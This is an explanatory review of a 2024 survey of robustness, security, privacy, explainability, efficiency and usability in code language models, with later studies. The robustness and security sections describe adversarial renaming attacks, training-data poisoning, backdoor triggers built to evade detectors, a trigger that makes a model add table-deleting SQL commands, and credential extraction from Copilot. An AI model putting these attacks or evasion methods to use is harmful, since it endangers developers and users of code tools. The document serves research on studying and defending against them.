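# The 2024 survey by Zhou Yang, David Lo and colleagues of robustness, security, privacy, explainability, efficiency and usability in large language models for code

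## What the survey is and how it selected its papers

A language model for code is a large model, pretrained on a great deal of source code, that people use to complete, write, summarise, search or check programs. Microsoft's CodeBERT, released in 2020, was one of the first. It had 125 million parameters, and researchers mostly used it inside classifiers, for example to label a function as vulnerable or safe. Within three years, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT had brought much larger models into programmers' daily work.

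The usual measure of a language model for code is its accuracy, meaning how often its output is correct. Software engineers have long separated functional requirements (what a program must do) from non-functional ones (how quickly, efficiently, safely or conveniently it must do it). Yang, Sun and colleagues applied that distinction to the models themselves in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code*, posted on 12 March 2024. They asked what besides accuracy should count when someone builds or evaluates these models, and carried out a systematic literature review, which finds and selects papers by a stated, repeatable procedure. They describe it as the first on this topic.

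The survey has five authors. Zhou Yang, Zhensu Sun, Terry Yue Zhuo and David Lo gave Singapore Management University as their address, and Premkumar Devanbu gave the University of California, Davis. Yang was Lo's doctoral student and described his main focus on his homepage as "beyond accuracy of language models of code", so the survey covers the field of his thesis. He finished the doctorate in December 2024, according to *Zhou Yang*, his profile page at Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is now a fellow. Six months before the survey, Lo argued in *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering* (2023) that practitioners will not adopt AI tools they do not trust. He outlined one roadmap towards trustworthy tools and another towards tools that work well alongside people. The survey reviews the evidence that work on these roadmaps would have to start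 from.

### Accuracy and the six properties

Researchers often measure a classifier's accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases the model flags that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that it flags). For code generation they report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes the tests for the task. A model can score well on either measure and still be unreliable. Early on, the survey describes a vulnerability detector that is accurate on ordinary inputs but changes its prediction when someone renames a few local variables.

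Yang and colleagues group the properties that accuracy does not measure under six headings. Robustness is a model's ability to perform consistently and correctly when its input changes slightly. A code generator lacks it if two users who word the same request differently get programs of different quality. They use "security" to mean a model's resistance to attempts to manipulate its behaviour. An attacker might fill public repositories with vulnerable code and inflate their popularity with fake accounts, hoping that somebody collects them as training data. Privacy covers information about a model that its owner does not mean to disclose, as well as the personal data and rights of the people whose code was used for training. For example, a model may reproduce a password that a developer left in a public repository.

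Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its output. A vulnerability detector that shows similar vulnerable snippets beside its warning is more explainable than one that only answers yes or no. Efficiency concerns the time, memory, energy and data needed to train and use a model. CodeBERT takes about 1.5 seconds per input on a desktop processor and occupies 481 MB, while one group of tool builders considered 50 MB a reasonable limit for an editor plug-in. Usability is how easy a model is to learn and use and how much it helps its users get work done. A completion tool that suggests only a few tokens at a time saves the programmer little typing, but the programmer may have to delete most of a suggestion that runs to many lines.

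The six properties overlap, as the authors acknowledge. Robustness could have come under security, but they kept it separate because so many papers deal with it. Their narrow definition of security is more awkward, because it covers only attacks on the model. In the introduction they cite a well-known study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the programs they had Copilot generate. No attacker tampered with Copilot in that study, so such insecure code doesn't properly fit any of the six properties, although many readers would look for it first under "security".

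### From database query to reading list

The authors first limited the survey to papers about models that work on source code and related software artefacts, leaving out models for binary code, assembly code and domain-specific languages. They counted CodeBERT as the first language model for code and included everything after it, up to commercial services such as Copilot and ChatGPT. A paper also had to be about a quality other than accuracy.

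Yang, Lo and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, because it indexes preprints. These matter in a field where an earlier review had found 62% of its 229 papers on the preprint server arXiv. They also chose DBLP because previous surveys had suggested that its results include everything the big publishers' databases return.

Each query joined three groups of words. The code words were "program", "software" and "code", the model words were "model" and "learn", and the third group depended on the property. Written out in full, with a bar for "or" and a plus sign for "and", the query for explainability was:

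(program | software | code) + (model | learn) + (interpret | explain)

Many of the property words are stems, so "interpret" also matches "interpretable" and "interpretation". The table lists all the property words and the number of papers the authors report for each property.

| Property | Property words in the query | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | robust, adversa, attack, perturb, nois, error | 27 |
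| Security | secur, breach, vulnerabl, safe, defense | 16 |
| Privacy | privacy, sensitive, membership, leak, confidential | 16 |
| Explainability | interpret, explain | no figure in the text |
| Efficiency | efficien, speed, latency, memory, energy, compress | 21 |
| Usability | usability, user, experience, productivity, flow, learnability, accessibility, interface | 20 |
| Other (reviews and discussions) | none | 11 |

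The authors ran this search on 2 December 2023. Two of them independently read the titles and abstracts of the results to decide which papers were relevant. The first three authors discussed any disagreements until they reached consensus. The authors do not report how many records the queries returned or how often the two readers disagreed.

To be included, a paper had to discuss one of the properties, propose a method, study, tool or dataset aimed at one, or introduce a way to measure one. The authors excluded papers not in English, papers of fewer than five pages, second versions of the same study, and evaluations of models that are not large language models. They made exceptions to the last rule, discussing work on older models "when necessary" to show how a line of research developed. They also seem to have made an exception to the length rule, because their evidence on productivity includes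 a paper by Saki Imai on Copilot as a pair programmer, which their reference list shows as three pages long. Perhaps they cited it without counting it among the selected papers.

The authors then found more papers by snowballing, which means following the selected papers' references backwards and their citations forwards. They used the interface of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and screened each new batch as before. They stopped when a round produced no new papers. The process took eight rounds and added 23 papers. They ran the last search on 15 February 2024, less than four weeks before they posted the survey.

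Snowballing mattered more for some properties than the small number suggests. DBLP stores titles, authors and venues but no abstracts, so the search could only find a paper if its title had a word from each group. Many studies of how people work with Copilot do not have such titles. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, by Sida Peng and colleagues, contains no code word and no model word. The user studies by Imai and by Hussein Mozannar, James Prather, Albert Ziegler and Jenny Liang, each of the last four with colleagues, have neither "model" nor "learn" in their titles. The printed query could not have returned any of these six papers, all of which the authors discuss under usability. They must have found them through snowballing or already known them. They could easily have missed a user study that few people had cited by early 2024, so the usability count is probably the most likely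 of the six to be too low.

### The counts, and where they disagree

The authors also came across 51 papers that examine the same properties in older models, such as code2vec, a small neural network from 2019 that turns a piece of code into a list of numbers. They compare the two groups to show how research interests have shifted. They report similar numbers of papers on robustness and explainability for old and new models, but found only 2 security papers on older models and 16 on language models for code. They conclude that the newer models created a demand for research on security, privacy, usability and efficiency. The comparison is fairer because the search queries weren't restricted to large models, but the snowballing started from papers on the newer ones.

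The authors count the properties carelessly. In the abstract they say there are seven but name six, and in the conclusion they reach seven only by naming privacy twice. They may have dropped a property late in the writing, perhaps fairness, which Yang's homepage lists among the properties he studies, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

The authors give inconsistent totals for the papers they reviewed. They report 146 papers after the database search and screening, then say that snowballing added 23 and brought the total to 146. They probably had 123 papers before snowballing and put the final figure in the wrong place. But in the conclusion they say that they reviewed 215 papers, and adding the 51 papers on older models to the 146 gives only 197. They also report that 32.6% of the papers are preprints. No whole number of papers out of 146 gives that percentage, since 47 would be 32.2%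 and 48 would be 32.9%, but 70 out of 215 rounds to 32.6%. They seem to have calculated some of their statistics on one set of papers and some on another.

The text gives no count for explainability. The counts for the other properties sum to 111, which would leave 35 of the 146 papers for it. That would make explainability clearly the largest group, yet the survey says that robustness, with 27 papers, attracts the most attention. A count of 35 is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to older models. Robustness and explainability would together have 62 papers on newer models, so the 51 papers on older ones could not include similar numbers for both.

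One possible explanation is that the main count included studies of older models. The survey's explainability section cites about 35 studies, but the authors describe seven of these as work on older models. They also date the 146 papers from 2019 onwards, a year before the model they call the first of its kind. Without the seven, explainability would have at most 28 papers, roughly level with robustness, and the total would no longer be 146. The paper does not list which of its 271 references belong to the 146, so readers cannot check this by recounting.

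These slips undermine any claim about how researchers divide their attention. The survey is not a reliable source for the claim that robustness is the most studied property, or for the share of the field that appears only in preprints. The contrast on security is safer, because a ratio of eight to one would still be large after a good deal of miscounting. The findings on each property do not depend on the totals. When the survey reports that an attack fooled a model, for example, the claim rests on a cited study that readers can look up.

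### How much weight the evidence bears

Yang and colleagues do not report grading the quality of the studies they selected, which is a weakness that affects their findings. Reviewers often grade studies in a systematic review, by sample size or design for instance, so that strong evidence counts for more than weak. In this survey, a close observation of 21 programmers and an analysis of 2,631 survey responses appear side by side as findings about Copilot, and preprints appear alongside refereed papers. In their discussion of threats to validity, Yang and colleagues consider whether they might have missed relevant or recent papers, but do not discuss the quality of the papers they found.

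Yang, Lo and their three co-authors were partly reviewing their own work. Of the survey's 271 references, 24 have at least one of the five as an author. That is under a tenth, and unsurprising for a group that entered the field early. But the survey's argument relies heavily on some of the 24. These include the first attack on code models to require natural-looking variable names, a backdoor designed to evade detectors, a study of what code models memorise, a method for telling whether a given piece of code was in the training data, and the compression of CodeBERT to 3 MB. Yang and Lo are authors of all five of these papers. Other teams' results support several of the same conclusions, but the survey's authors had a stake in which results they featured.

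There is no sign that the survey has passed peer review, which would probably have caught its arithmetic errors. The reference line on its first page is placeholder text from the publisher's template. It has a dummy identifier and names the *Journal of the ACM* and October 2023, which is why some citations give the wrong year. Yang's old homepage listed the survey as "under review". On 7 March 2026, DBLP's list of his publications, *Zhou Yang 0003*, still had only the preprint of the survey. By then, *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* had published a companion paper on the ecosystem of language models for code, which Yang, Devanbu and Lo wrote with Jieke Shi and posted two months after the survey. U-A-Goose, the research group that Yang now leads at the University of Alberta, announced several acceptances up to March 2026, none of them for the survey.

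## Robustness, security and privacy: how models for code can be misled or made to leak

People can exploit a model for code by planting material in its training data or by editing the input to the trained model. They can also study the model's outputs, without altering anything, to learn what the training data contained.

### Robustness

Most robustness tests use semantics-preserving transformations, which are edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a C function copies a user's name into a 16-byte array called `buf` without checking the name's length, and a detector gives the function a 92% chance of being vulnerable. Someone then renames the array `title` throughout. The detector's estimate falls to 40% and it classifies the function as safe, although a long name will still overflow the array. The renamed function is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so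 that the model gets it wrong. Presumably the detector had learned to associate names like `buf` with unsafe copying, and relied on the name more than on the missing check.

In a white-box test, the tester can see the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The tester uses them to choose which names in the code to change. In a black-box test, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, as with Copilot. Testers then usually try many edits, keep those that make the model less sure of the right answer, and build on them. They can also use transfer, finding adversarial examples for a model they control and trying them on the target. Yang and colleagues cite one team whose examples, made with gradients on a small code model, also fooled several larger ones, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives only limited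 protection.

The simplest defence, which needs no retraining, is to replace every variable name with the same "unknown" marker before the model reads the code. Renaming variables then can't affect the result, but the model also loses the information in the names, so its accuracy falls. Noam Yefet and colleagues found a better compromise by removing only the names that looked out of place.

Most other defences involve retraining the model, usually on a mix of original and adversarial examples. One team found that training against weak attacks that need little computation also protected a model against stronger ones, and others improved accuracy as well as robustness. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and researchers had mostly tried it on small models and datasets. Tests of robustness had also mostly used small models and datasets. Yang and colleagues concluded that models for code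 have low robustness, but they could cite only four studies of recent large code generators.

Their conclusion still holds for some of the smaller models. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested five program-repair models from the PLBART and CodeT5 families, giving each model ten attempts per bug. (Yang here is Jinqiu Yang of Concordia University, not the survey's lead author.) Renaming a single local variable cut the share of bugs fixed by 50% to 57%. For the middle-sized CodeT5, the share fell from 24.8% to 12.3%. Renaming a parameter instead changed the results by less than 6%, and Rabbi and Yang do not firmly explain the difference.

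Results for general-purpose models are more mixed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu (who also co-wrote the survey) and Barr (2026) gave 14 models short Python functions and asked them to predict the output for a given input. They then replaced the names in each function with common ones from unrelated projects. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%. Ten of the eleven open models lost less than five points, though they had started much lower, between 12% and 69%.

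Spiess and colleagues leave the cause of GPT-5.2's fall to future research. They ran the commercial models on default settings and do not report how much reasoning each did before answering, so the comparison may not be fair. Another of their results suggests that GPT-5.2's 99% score was unusually high. When they reworded the prompt to tell the models to track types and consider exceptions, GPT-5.2 scored only 76% on the unaltered functions, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 99%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had been trained on this benchmark, which dates from 2024, and recalled the answers only when both the prompt and the code were familiar. Spiess and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the 99% overstated the model's ability, and renaming did little to reduce that ability.

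Predicting the output of a short function also differs considerably from what programmers now ask models to do. In *A Jagged Frontier* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues tested coding agents, which explore a whole repository and edit it over many steps. They took 54 software issues and rewrote the surrounding code with random selections from 14 transformations, such as renaming local variables, swapping the branches of a condition and adding code that never runs. For each issue, they ran an agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They tested 16 configurations, combining four models, two agent programs and two benchmarks. The success rate fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Six of the falls were statistically significant, while chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one.

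Three issues account for about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's 6.7-point fall. In one failed run, the model searched the repository for a word from the issue and was misled by dead code containing that word, which the researchers had planted. Another agent looked through the commit history, noticed the alterations and reverted them. No model was consistently the most robust. On the same benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one agent program and 5.5 in the other. The rewriting also raised the cost of successful runs by as much as 22.9%.

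On this evidence, the robustness of recent large models varies considerably with the task and the software around them, and the average losses are often small, so "low robustness" is too sweeping a description. But Mahmud and colleagues chose their edits at random, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. Many of the attacks in the survey searched for the most harmful edits, and a similar search against coding agents could well find larger drops.

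### Security

Most of the security work that Yang and colleagues found concerns data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. Some attackers only want to make the model perform worse. Others want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a tool that summarises code changes might describe an unsafe change as harmless whenever the trigger is present. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

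Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw the boundaries differently in *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers that also counts adversarial examples as a security threat. The practical difference is that adversarial examples exploit weaknesses a finished model already has, while poisoning creates new ones during training.

Researchers first used crude triggers for code models, inserting the same line of dead code into every poisoned example or varying the line according to a simple grammar. Later they hid triggers in comments, made small changes to function names, or had a language model write a statement to suit each program. The stealthy backdoor that Yang and Lo helped design uses a method for finding adversarial examples to choose variable names separately for each program. These names are the trigger, so the poisoned examples have no obvious phrase in common.

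A common defence, called spectral signature, uses a model's internal representation of each training example, which is a list of numbers. It finds the directions in which these lists vary most and removes the examples furthest along them, in the hope that poisoned examples share something unusual. Goutham Ramakrishnan and Aws Albarghouthi reported detection rates close to 100% with an improved version. But when Yao Wan and colleagues tried spectral signature on a poisoned CodeBERT, it caught only 6.10% of the poisoned examples, and only 8.63% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Developers also struggled to pick out poisoned code, with an F1 score of 0.43 in a study by Weisong Sun and colleagues.

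Yang and colleagues concluded that existing detectors fail against stealthy attacks and called for better ones. The work on newer triggers supports this conclusion, but detection also failed against the crude triggers that Wan and colleagues used, so stealth can't be the whole reason.

Another reason may be that so few examples are poisoned. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang, Lo and colleagues (2025) put only 20 poisoned examples in the training data for models that summarise Java functions. They chose 20 because half of the repositories in their dataset contribute at least that many functions, so an attacker who controlled one such repository could supply them all. Among 300,000 examples, 20 were enough for the simplest trigger to work 82.9% of the time on CodeT5. The number of poisoned examples mattered as well as their proportion, since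 20 in 200,000 had an effect but one in 10,000 had none.

The abstract emphasises a more extreme result, that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 can implant a backdoor. This is true, but the backdoor was weak. The best combination of trigger and model worked 14.1% of the time, and all the others tested with that many poisoned examples worked less than 3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also report that spectral signature found none of the poisoned examples in two smaller datasets, one with 8 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 20 among 300,000. Following earlier practice, they flagged only one and a half times as many examples as they had poisoned, or 12 in the first test and 30 in the second. A worried developer might be willing to discard far more data than that, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

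The study has other limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. They used three models that are small by current standards, on one task and in one programming language. They also updated the models after each training example, which favours the attacker because clean examples don't dilute the poisoned ones. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% when they raised the batch size from 1 to 32. The experiments don't test whether 20 poisoned examples could compromise a large commercial model.

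Detection has improved somewhat since the survey. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 settings of the spectral signature defence against nine attacks and found that a setting other than the usual one worked best in six cases. In the most striking case, the attacker poisoned 5% of the data with a grammar-based trigger. The backdoor still worked every time after the defence was run with the usual setting, but only 4.29% of the time with the best setting.

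However, the best setting differed from attack to attack, and a real defender would not know which attack to expect. The new settings also required discarding 10% or 15% of the training data. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, the simplest trigger still worked every time after retuning. Le and colleagues tested only poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, so they have not solved the problem of a few poisoned examples among hundreds of thousands.

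### Privacy

Models for code can leak personal data because they memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. If a training file has a copyright line with a developer's name and email address, a model given the first half of the line may complete it with the real address. Yang, Lo and others had found that models are more likely to memorise a passage the more often it occurs in the training data, so removing duplicates should help.

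The survey reports figures from two studies of commercial tools. Niu and colleagues wrote prompts that seemed likely to draw out private information from Copilot, and 43 of them, about 8%, did so. Huang and colleagues extracted 2,702 hard-coded credentials from Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. These counts show that leaks were possible, but they are a poor basis for comparing the two products because Yang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts behind each count or say how many of the credentials were real and still worked.

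Someone looking for leaks needs a way to tell memorised passages from code that the model has made up. This is a use of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. One common clue is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model processes), it is:

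perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to N )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a random key is written in hexadecimal and each digit is one token, a model that was not trained on the key can only give each correct digit a probability of about 1/16, so the perplexity is about 16. If the model has memorised the key and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1.

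Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model has memorised a text, since any model can easily predict a long row of zeros. Researchers therefore compare a text's perplexity with its size after compression by zlib, a standard compression library. The row of zeros shrinks to almost nothing, but a random key shrinks much less. If the model predicts a text easily and zlib can't shrink it much, the text was probably in the model's training data. Researchers can also compare the text's perplexity under a second model. Yang, Lo and others used comparisons like these to find names, email addresses and IP addresses that an open model called CodeParrot had memorised.

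A developer who suspects that a company trained a model on their repository without permission can also use membership inference to gather evidence. A defence that hides which texts a model has seen will therefore also hide unauthorised training.

Owners can make their code easier to trace by watermarking it: they add inconspicuous patterns before publishing it and later check whether a model has learned them. Zhensu Sun, a co-author of the survey, helped develop one such watermark, which works rather like a harmless backdoor. Some researchers have proposed that owners go further and poison their own code, so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a worse model.

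Model developers had begun to clean their training data. The developers of InCoder replaced email addresses with placeholders, and those of SantaCoder removed the secrets that a scanner detected. But Yang and colleagues found no study that measured whether such cleaning worked or how it affected a model's other properties. Yang has since worked on erasing secrets from a trained model and on limiting what a model can learn from any one example, but this work leaves the question about cleaning open.

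Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, took the first approach, unlearning. They scanned 5.3 million Python files from a popular training set and found apparent secrets or personal data in about 18% of them. They then tested each of two small models on roughly half a million of these files. Each model had memorised sensitive data from more than 70% of the files it was tested on, or about 7% of the whole training set. They counted data as memorised if the model predicted more of the sensitive tokens correctly than it averaged on code it had never seen, which is a lower bar than reproducing a whole password.

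One way to erase a secret from a model is to reverse the usual training step on the sensitive tokens, which makes the model less likely to produce them, while training normally on the surrounding code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut measured memorisation by 93.89% on average, and the model kept at least 99% of its score on a standard programming test. It took about 47 seconds per example, far less than retraining. The older CodeParrot kept only 89% of its score. Someone must also find the secrets first, and the main experiments erased only 32 examples at a time.

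Differential privacy does not require anyone to find the secrets. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the results look much the same with or without the example, so an observer can learn little about it. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on the model during training and adding random noise, but the noise makes the model worse.

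*PrivCode* (2025) describes a way to reduce this drawback. The researchers train a small model with differential privacy, use it to generate synthetic code, and then train a larger model on that code in the ordinary way. The privacy guarantee still holds because the larger model is never trained on the private data. This method protects the code but assumes that the instructions paired with it are public. *PrivCode++* (2026), by Liu, Gong and colleagues including Yang and his fellow survey author Terry Yue Zhuo, extends the protection to the instructions. When the researchers planted fake secrets in the training data, their model leaked none of them, while earlier methods leaked up to 40% in some categories. Their model also solved more tasks at the first attempt than other methods that protect both code and instructions, by up to 8.2 percentage points when following instructions and up to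 19.3 when completing code.

These are strong results, but the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not secrets that a model memorised during its original training. It also applies to one example at a time, so it gives weaker protection to a password that appears in many files. Models are most likely to memorise such repeated passages.

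## Explainability, efficiency and usability: whether models for code can be understood, afforded and worked with

Even when nobody attacks it, a model can give wrong answers, run too slowly or take up more of a programmer's time than it saves. The other half of the survey is about these problems.

### Explainability

The previous section described a detector that gave a C function a 92% chance of being vulnerable, but only 40% after someone renamed the array `buf`. Yang and colleagues cover several methods a researcher could use to find out why the detector gave the 92% estimate.

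One method is attention analysis. Most current language models are transformers, which process each token by drawing on the other tokens to different degrees. Researchers can inspect these degrees, called attention weights. If the detector puts a lot of weight on `buf` and little on the line that copies the user's name, it may have relied on the array's name. But a large weight only means that the model took in information from a token, and later steps may not use that information.

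In probing, researchers train a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If the classifier can tell from these numbers whether a function checks the length of its input, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it to produce its answer.

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME removes or changes random tokens, records the model's answer to each variant, and fits a simple formula that predicts the answers from the tokens present. The tokens with the largest weights in the formula are the explanation. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, the credit for feature i is:

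φᵢ = the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders of adding the features, where S is the set added before i

Suppose the only features are the name `buf` and the copying instruction. The detector's estimate is 10% with neither, 70% with the name alone, 40% with the instruction alone and 92% with both. The name adds 60 points if it comes first and 52 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 56. The instruction adds 30 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, so its credit is 26. The two credits add up to 82, the difference between 10% and 92%. The name gets more than two-thirds of the credit, although it has no bearing on whether the code is safe.

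Yang and colleagues found that explanations from different methods can contradict one another, as one would expect of methods that measure different things. However, much of the evidence comes from applying LIME, SHAP and similar tools to defect predictors that were not large language models. They also found that most studies explained classifiers and few explained code generation, which is harder to explain because a generated program results from hundreds of predictions. They concluded that researchers had mostly tried to understand models for their own purposes and had not met the needs of end users.

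*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to generation. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, splits a prompt into meaningful parts, such as individual requirements, and measures how much the output changes when it removes different combinations of them. Working with parts also makes the calculation feasible, because splitting a 200-token prompt into eight parts reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

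The researchers tested FeatureSHAP by adding irrelevant sentences to prompts, including one about zebras finding their way through caves. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences an average score between 0.010 and 0.049 out of 1, depending on the model and task, while random scoring gave them 0.16 to 0.19. This is an easy test because FeatureSHAP scores each part of a prompt by its effect on the output, and the researchers kept only the cases where the added sentence left the output unchanged.

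They also asked 37 people to rate six explanations each, and the median rating for usefulness was 4 out of 5. About 70% of the participants were students and 18.9% worked in industry. The researchers did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone catch a faulty program. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements.

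*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a tool that colours each generated token according to the probability the model gave it. Users can also see the alternatives, choose one and let the model continue from there. Esmaeili reports no user study, but in an earlier experiment covered by the survey, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to need to edit, and participants finished their tasks faster. This suggests that Esmaeili's tool could help too, although a model's own probabilities may be a worse guide to where the mistakes are.

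The probabilities that models assign to programs were a poor guide to correctness in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025), which tested how well four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could identify the one correct program among four. On the harder of two benchmarks, the program to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only about 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Asking the models how confident they were worked better, with a best result of 41%. The researchers then compared the models' hidden states for correct and incorrect programs and found a pattern that distinguished them. Choosing by this pattern was right 50% to 56% of the time.

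However, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution, and the incorrect ones came from other language models, so the pattern might partly reflect how the programs were written. The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by using the pattern to choose among a model's own attempts. On the easier benchmark, this raised the success rate by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for the best existing ranking method. The pattern was less reliable when they derived it from different data, with an accuracy between 12% and 48% on the harder four-program test.

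Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five models for the role each variable plays, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value so far. The probes scored a variable with a given role higher than one without it about 91% of the time. But when the researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the probes still classified it as having that role in 68% to 71% of cases. The scores usually fell, but often not by enough to change the classification.

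These last two studies measure what researchers can extract from a model. This may eventually lead to useful tools, but neither study measures any benefit to programmers. Of the newer work here, only FeatureSHAP has evidence from users, in the form of their opinions.

### Efficiency

The survey's main measures of efficiency are a model's size, its latency (the time it takes to process an input) and the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) it performs. Size depends on the number of parameters and the space each one occupies. CodeBERT's 125 million parameters occupy 32 bits (4 bytes) each, or about 500 million bytes in total, which roughly accounts for the model's 481 MB.

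Svyatkovskiy and colleagues proposed the 50 MB limit for plug-ins but preferred 3 MB, which would let a tool run even on the cheap hardware some students learn on. Such limits mattered because most code editors run on the programmer's own machine and work offline. Copilot avoids them by running its model on remote servers, but it needs an internet connection.

One way to shrink a model is quantisation, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. To convert a group of parameters A to 8-bit whole numbers, a common method is:

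quantised A = round(127 × A / the largest absolute value in A)

If the largest value is 0.5, a parameter of 0.013 becomes 3, which converts back to about 0.0118. The model becomes four times smaller, but many of its parameters have small errors like this one. CodeBERT would still take up about 120 MB, or about 60 MB with 4-bit numbers, so quantisation alone could not meet the 50 MB limit.

In 2022, Jieke Shi and colleagues compressed CodeBERT to 3 MB with knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They first used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate designs and keeps the best, to choose the small model's design. They then trained it to reproduce CodeBERT's outputs. An output such as "92% likely to be vulnerable" gives it more information than the label "vulnerable".

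The compressed model was about 160 times smaller than CodeBERT and kept 96.15% of its performance on vulnerability prediction. It was only 4.31 times faster, which would reduce CodeBERT's time per input from 1.5 seconds to about 0.35. In a later study, Shi and colleagues produced 3 MB models that were up to 76 times faster than the originals, with an average loss in effectiveness of 1.67%.

These are good results for small classifiers, but they do not show that a 3 MB model could write useful programs. Even for CodeBERT, compression works better in some settings than others. In *On the Compression of Language Models for Code*, d'Aloisio, Traini and colleagues (2024) compared distillation, quantisation and pruning (removing the least important parameters) on three tasks, and found that the effects varied greatly with the task and the method.

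Parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead saves resources when someone adapts a model to a new task, though the finished model is as large as before. The most popular version, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 768 by 768 parameters, which has 589,824 entries, LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two thin tables, one 768 by 8 and the other 8 by 768. Together these have only 12,288 entries, about 2% as many. Yang and colleagues found that parameter-efficient methods performed about as well as full fine-tuning and helped when training data was scarce.

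Researchers knew that making models more efficient could reduce their accuracy somewhat, but Yang and colleagues concluded that the effect on robustness and security was unclear. Two studies from 2025 examine that effect for quantisation.

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested 12 models with between 350 million and 33 billion parameters, before and after quantisation. They altered programming prompts by capitalising random letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. They then compared how much the two versions' success rates fell:

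relative robustness = fall in the original model's success rate / fall in the quantised model's success rate

A value above 1 means that the quantised model was more robust. This happened in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%), while the original was more robust in 54 (42.86%) and 7 were ties. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantised models are often more robust, but the evidence for a general advantage is weak. If each of the 119 untied comparisons were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Many of the comparisons also use the same model and the same programming problems, so they provide less evidence than 119 independent tests would.

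After quantisation, models with 1 to 3 billion parameters tended to become more robust, while those with more than 7 billion tended to become less so. There were exceptions, and the study does not establish why size would matter. Still, quantisation did not cause a general collapse in robustness.

The second study, on backdoors, is *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* by Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to turn questions into database queries, and poisoned half of the training examples so that a trigger would make the models add a command to delete a database table. The results table shows how often the models added the command in 1,024 tests.

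| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Code Llama | 79% | 76% | 56% |

Quantisation made little difference to Llama-2, but 4-bit storage made the attack on Code Llama noticeably less successful. The attack still worked more than half the time, so this is hardly a defence. Oddly, without any poisoning, Code Llama was much better at the ordinary task at 4 bits than at full precision, which suggests that the fine-tuning had not gone well. Its result may therefore not carry over to other models.

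Quantisation can even help an attacker. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) showed for translation and political text that a backdoor can stay dormant until someone quantises the model. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests on the compressed version they intend to use.

### Usability

Yang and colleagues describe the evidence on productivity as mixed. The best-known positive result comes from a trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which 95 professional programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with access to Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial gives good evidence of a benefit but only a rough idea of its size.

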